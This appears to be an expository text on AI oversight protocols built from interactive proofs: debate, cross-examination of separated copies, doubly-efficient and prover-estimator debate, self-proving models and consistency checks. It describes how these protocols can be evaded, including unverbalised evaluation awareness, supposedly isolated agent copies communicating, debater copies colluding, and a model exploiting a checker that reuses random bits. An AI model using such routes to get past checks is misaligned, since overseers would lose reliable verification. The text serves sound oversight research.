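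A model's written answers reveal only part of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, breaks down the test conversations by turn. In 6.5% of turns, the model's internal activity suggested awareness that didn't appear in its text. In 0.8% only the text showed awareness, and in 0.3% both did. Anyone who read only the text would therefore have missed about 86% of the turns with clear signs of awareness. The internal evidence was ambiguous in a further 9.4% of turns. Anthropic also reported significant and not always verbalised awareness in Claude Mythos 5, a later model, and described "concerning hints" in Claude Opus 4.8 that appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

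Evaluation awareness makes a model adaptive when the signs of a test are spread over several questions. For example, a model that sees all three questions of the standard linearity test in one conversation can recognise their pattern, which is not visible in any single question.

### Copies that are supposed to be separate

Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same strategy. Sharing a strategy is harmless as long as the copies can't communicate while the verifier questions them, and the same is true of the provers in a multi-prover proof.

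METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Running copies of a model in separate sessions therefore doesn't ensure that they are isolated if they share tools, and methods that compare copies or split questions between them fail without that isolation.

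### Training between checks

Developers also change models on purpose, by training them further. A program checker's guarantee holds for every fixed function, so it holds for the function that the model computes after an update, without any new measurement. This is true even if the developer trained the model on the checker's earlier verdicts, provided that the checker draws new random bits for each check and the update doesn't happen in the middle of one.

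Reusing the random bits would break the guarantee. Suppose a verifier checks every 2 × 2 matrix product by Freivalds' method but always uses the vector (1, 0), which tests only the first column of the product. If the developer rewards the model for passing the check, the reward does not penalize errors in the second column, and the model could give wrong answers that always pass.

An error rate measured for F₁ doesn't carry over to F₂, even if the training was on an unrelated subject. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their test could detect the change in its Wikipedia text more than half the time. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single training step in some models by monitoring their output probabilities. These tests detect that the function has changed, but they don't measure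 whether its error rate has gone up or down.

If the old version is still available, the user can bound the new error rate without knowing any right answers. F₂ can be wrong on a question only if F₁ was also wrong or the two versions disagree, so F₂'s error rate is at most F₁'s plus the rate of disagreement. If the two versions agree on 300 random questions, the user can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of questions. If they do, and F₁ erred on 1% of questions, F₂ errs on less than 2%. The sample has to come from the questions users ask, since the two versions might agree on questions that look like tests and differ on others.

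The linear corrector can tolerate an update in the middle of a correction request. Suppose it gets its answer for r from F₁ and its answer for x + r from F₂. Each question is still uniformly random, so the vote is wrong with probability at most e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the two versions. If both rates are 1%, the bound is 2%, the same as without an update.

A checker for fixed solvers lacks this general protection, because its guarantee applies when all the answers come from F₁ or all come from F₂, but not when they are a mixture. If the model changes during a check, the verifier should discard the answers and start again with new random bits.

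## What do AI oversight protocols assume about the model they question?

People increasingly have to judge AI answers that they could not have worked out themselves. Several proposals for doing this borrow from interactive proofs, with a person, or a simple program acting for them, as the verifier and the model as the prover. Many of these protocols let the model adapt freely but then need something else to stay fixed, such as a copy of the model or the judgement of the person asking.

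### Debate between two models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent can gain by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Bob makes her split the total, and she says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob knows that the first count is wrong and challenges it. Alice now says three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the second. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 9 is prime, and the judge only needs to know that 9 = 3 × 3. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 rounds.

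If Alice's total is false, at least one of its parts must be false too, so she can lose the debate even if she adapts every claim to Bob's challenges. The halving protocol that Rothblum started from works the same way, except that the verifier tosses a coin to choose a half, whereas Bob chooses knowing which half is false.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE for a polynomial-time judge. Their theorem puts no limit on the debaters' memory or computing power, but it treats the judge as a fixed algorithm and needs an honest rival who plays well. If that rival can't find the false part of the other debater's argument, or has a reason not to point it out, the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

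Debaters may also remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't change optimal play, because in a repeated game with a winner and a loser each round, neither player can do better than by treating each round as a separate game. This argument covers only agents that aim to win every debate, so it wouldn't apply to two copies of a model that took turns letting each other win.

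The proposal also relies on a fixed solver after training. Irving and colleagues run debates during training, but they note that a deployed system can stop after stating its answer. The user then relies on the model to answer as it did when a debate would follow, just as a self-corrector relies on an earlier self-test. This inference fails if the model changes or can tell whether a debate will follow.

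An experiment in the same paper measured how much a liar gains by adapting. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two search programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other, the liar, argued for a wrong one. In one version the liar had to name its digit at the start, and in the other it won if the judge preferred any wrong digit at the end.

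| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest side wins, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the first version, the liar could not change its lie during the game, but it could pick the best of the nine wrong digits for each image. With four pixels, letting it change the lie raised its success rate from 14.8% to 40.3%. The players could test their moves on the judge, so these figures describe nearly perfect play against a weak classifier, not arguments made to people.

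### Questioning a copy that hasn't heard the rest

Human debates ran into the same problem. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, describes debates about physics puzzles, starting in late 2019, in which one person defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early debates without a fixed structure were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them, partly because dishonest debaters could change what their words meant.

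In one puzzle about an iceberg with a large air bubble, the liar argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The liar waited to see which step the opponent attacked, then chose the meaning that made that step true.

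To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent, taken just after the opponent made the claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't base its answers on which meaning will be convenient. A dishonest debater must either settle the details in advance, which lets the honest debater attack the flaw, or risk contradictory answers that the honest debater can show to the judge.

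This is the separated-copies method, with a debater instead of the verifier asking the questions. If a copy of the liar would give one particular answer to each question more than half the time, those answers form a fixed table, and the honest debater can argue as if the liar had written it down. If the liar later contradicts an entry, at least one of ten fresh copies will give the original answer, exposing the contradiction, with probability above 99.9%.

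Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination, in which a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate is questioned, raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Replacing a single adaptive prover with several separated ones brings the same increase. The copy must have no access to anything said after it was made. If it can read the later debate, its answers are further statements in an ordinary debate, which can't go beyond PSPACE. Running the copy in a new session doesn't guarantee this separation, as METR's investigation of supposedly isolated agents showed.

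The theorem also describes optimal play, which training may never reach. Barnes and colleagues think the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, so whatever strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would want to change its own. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. Because all four players are copies of each other, anything that helps a player predict its teammate also helps it predict its opponents.

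Honest debaters can also give inconsistent answers. Barnes and colleagues suggested a version for human teams in which a debater's partner stands in for the earlier copy. A reader who proposed a variant with yes-or-no questions conceded that an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently. Kilian and Rubinfeld had the same concern about using repeated questions to catch provers.

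### When human judgement has to be the fixed function

The first debate theorems gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, even if the liar's power is unlimited. They treat a task as a long computation that sometimes consults human judgement, such as going through a contract sentence by sentence. Their simplest protocol with cross-examination has three steps:

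1. Debater A writes out the result of every step.
2. Debater B names a step that A got wrong.
3. The verifier reads only the entries that this step depends on and checks it, consulting a person if necessary.

If the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by running the computation. For a computation of T steps, the verifier's work grows only with log T and the length of a single question to the human judge. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

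The verifier may get A's entries from separate copies of the model, or from the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. If A's context showed which step B had challenged, A could invent entries that made that one step look right, and a false result would pass. Another protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs no separated copies. It repeatedly halves the computation, as in the prime-counting example, but the verifier's work grows with the memory the computation uses.

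Both protocols assume that human judgement is a fixed function, with one answer to each question. In a more realistic version, people may disagree, but the human judge must still be a memoryless solver, with each judgement drawn independently from a distribution that depends only on the question.

In one of the paper's examples, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with clear methodological flaws. Debater A says that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If debater B disputes this, the verifier asks human raters, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

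How close they must be depends on K, a measure of how much the computation magnifies small errors. If every probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most about Kδ. With K = 1, the published protocol rejects A's figure if it differs from the raters' by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Measuring the raters' opinion that precisely takes about 20 million judgements for a single challenge. That number doesn't grow with T, but it grows with K². The paper's computer-checked proof uses different constants, and a tighter analysis might reduce them. Even so, opinions that drift by one percentage point between training and the challenge could still make an honest A lose.

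The protocol also needs copies that can't confer when it makes random choices. At each uncertain step, both debaters supply a number through separate copies, and the sum, which is random if either number is, decides the outcome. The theorem limits the probability of accepting a false claim to 2/5, and repetition can reduce it further. But if A's copy could see B's number before replying, A could state the right probabilities, leaving B nothing to challenge, and still choose the outcome of every step. A could then get almost any false claim accepted, as long as some sequence of possible outcomes leads to it.

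A fixed judge can also be consistently wrong. The theorems guarantee the output the computation would give with the judge's answers, whether or not those answers are right. A program checker can catch errors in a fixed table because the verifier compares the entries with rules it knows to be correct. Here the human judgements are themselves the standard, so the verifier can't catch errors in them this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the judge gives wrong answers to some questions.

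Debate protocols use two debaters because the theorem that single-prover interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE is false when a computation can consult an oracle, an arbitrary source of answers. The theorem's proof needs the whole computation written out as formulas. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

### Errors that neither debater can find

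In doubly-efficient debate, debater A must write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Without that requirement, a dishonest debater can use an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find. Suppose N is a 600-digit number with two large prime factors, and A claims that N is prime. A splits the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor of N. The opponent, B, can quickly test that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, so B doesn't know which range to challenge. If each round splits the remaining range in two and B guesses which half to challenge, the chance that the range still contains a particular factor after 20 rounds is about one in a million.

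*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a way to reduce this problem. A still splits the question into q smaller ones and answers them, but B estimates the probability that each answer is right instead of picking one to challenge. Roughly, B doesn't have to find the false answer if no efficient method could tell it from the true ones. In an idealised version, if A hides the error again one level down, B's estimate is off by at most 1/q², or one percentage point when q = 10.

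The debaters in this protocol can adapt to each other, but its analysis, like that of hash-tree commitments, depends on what they can feasibly compute. Small errors in B's estimates are harmless only if the final answer doesn't magnify them, a condition similar to keeping K small in doubly-efficient debate.

### Models that prove their own answers

Another approach uses neither a rival nor a human judge. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand for one precisely defined problem and prove that it is sound. Its guarantee is as strong as an adaptive-sound checker's and holds even if the prover knows the verifier's code.

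The guarantee for the trained model is weaker. A model is "β-Self-Proving" if it gives an answer and proves it with probability at least β on an input drawn at random from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, such a model must be right on at least a fraction β − s of those inputs. β is an average over that distribution, and it may not hold for other inputs or after further training. Soundness doesn't depend on the model. If the user's questions change, the model may fail to prove its answers more often, but the verifier still accepts wrong answers with probability at most s.

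Amit and colleagues tested this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof of an answer y is two integers a and b such that y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the proof is −1 and 3, because −84 + 90 = 6. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 divides this sum, so none is larger than 6. The verifier only has to confirm the sum and check that 6 divides both numbers.

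A small language model with 6.3 million parameters was tested on finding the greatest common divisor of 1,000 new pairs of integers. Without training on proofs, it gave the right answer for 99.8% of pairs but proved none. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it was right on 98.8% and proved its answer on 60.3%. Rewarding it when the verifier accepted raised the share proven to about 78%. Training on examples that included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task, worked best, with 98.6% right and 96.0% proven.

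After the first kind of training, for more than a third of the test pairs, the model therefore gave a right answer but failed to prove it. A user would have to discard those answers or check them another way, but the verifier would never accept a wrong one. The verifier reads one short proof, as Freivalds' test reads one matrix, and asks no questions. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write such proofs, but doesn't test how well it can learn to answer a series of unpredictable questions.

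Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier as well. They study how a trusted model with limited computing power can learn to question more powerful, untrusted models. Their experiments use a small version of the graph isomorphism problem and a task in which language models check code.

A learned verifier could handle problems for which nobody knows how to write a verifier by hand, but it usually comes without a proof of soundness. It might learn to shuffle graphs using hidden coin flips, as the graph isomorphism checker does, and still misjudge some rare graphs. Its measured error rate applies only to the provers and inputs in the experiment. A prover trained against the finished verifier could find those rare graphs and use them every time. A soundness proof for a hand-written verifier would rule out such exploits.

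### What contradictions and agreement prove

A user can also look for mistakes without a proof or rival. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test whether a model's answers obey simple logical rules, even when nobody knows the right answers. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would both improve and worsen over time, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

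A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, if the rule is correct. If a model predicts a 100-metre record of 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 seconds for 2035, both can't be right, because a record never gets slower. This holds whether or not the model is a fixed function. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a model that answers at random might not repeat the mistake.

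Agreement with a consistency rule is much weaker evidence of accuracy. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. So does one that gives 10% to events that should get 90%, and vice versa.

Asking the questions in properly separated sessions stops the model from fitting its second answer to the first. Separation doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake both times, for instance if it misjudges a chess position and its mirror image in the same way.

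The test for linear functions also consists of consistency checks, but passing it proves much more, because a fixed function that nearly always passes must be close to some linear function. The checks that Fluri and colleagues describe can rule out some wrong answers, but no comparable theorem shows that a model with a high pass rate on them has a low error rate.

### The missing random self-reduction

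A fixed model would not be enough to make self-correction work for ordinary questions, because the linear corrector also needs a random self-reduction, which lets it succeed even if the program is always wrong on the input x.

Suppose a tenant asks a model, "Does clause 14 let me end the lease early?" A random self-reduction would replace this question with others, each of which looks like a random question from those used to measure the model's error rate. Together, the answers would have to determine the answer to the tenant's question. Researchers know how to do this for linear functions, polynomials and some other algebraic problems, but not for open-ended questions in natural language.

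The obvious substitutes fail in different ways:

- Rewording the question keeps the right answer the same, but every version is still about clause 14. If the model misreads the clause, eleven versions may produce eleven identical wrong votes.
- Splitting the question into smaller ones may make each easier, but they still depend on the lease. As the example of the 600-digit number shows, a single false answer among them can be very hard to find.
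- Mixing the question with unrelated ones makes it harder to notice that the tenant cares about clause 14. It doesn't change the model's answer to the question if the model is a fixed function.
- Encrypting the question can stop the model from singling it out, but homomorphic encryption makes the model compute the same function on the same input. If it gets the plain question wrong, it gets the encrypted one wrong too.

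Precise definitions alone don't solve the problem. Satisfiability has an exact definition and easily checked certificates, but it probably has no random self-reduction that chooses all its questions in advance. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has one unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Human judgement has even less structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the efficient methods from interactive proofs apply only to tasks with precise mathematical definitions. If human judgement could be any function, it would resemble the problem whose answers came from coin tosses, where the answers to other questions give no information about the answer the user wants. Real judgements do follow some rules, such as the rule that an extra felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail. But a self-corrector needs a rule that determines the missing answer, and these rules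 only exclude certain combinations of answers.

Parts of a question may still have the necessary structure. If the tenant wants to know the cost of leaving early, a self-corrector can handle a large multiplication in the calculation, provided the solver is fixed and rarely makes mistakes when multiplying random pairs of numbers. The self-corrector can't determine whether the lease allows the tenant to leave or which numbers to multiply.
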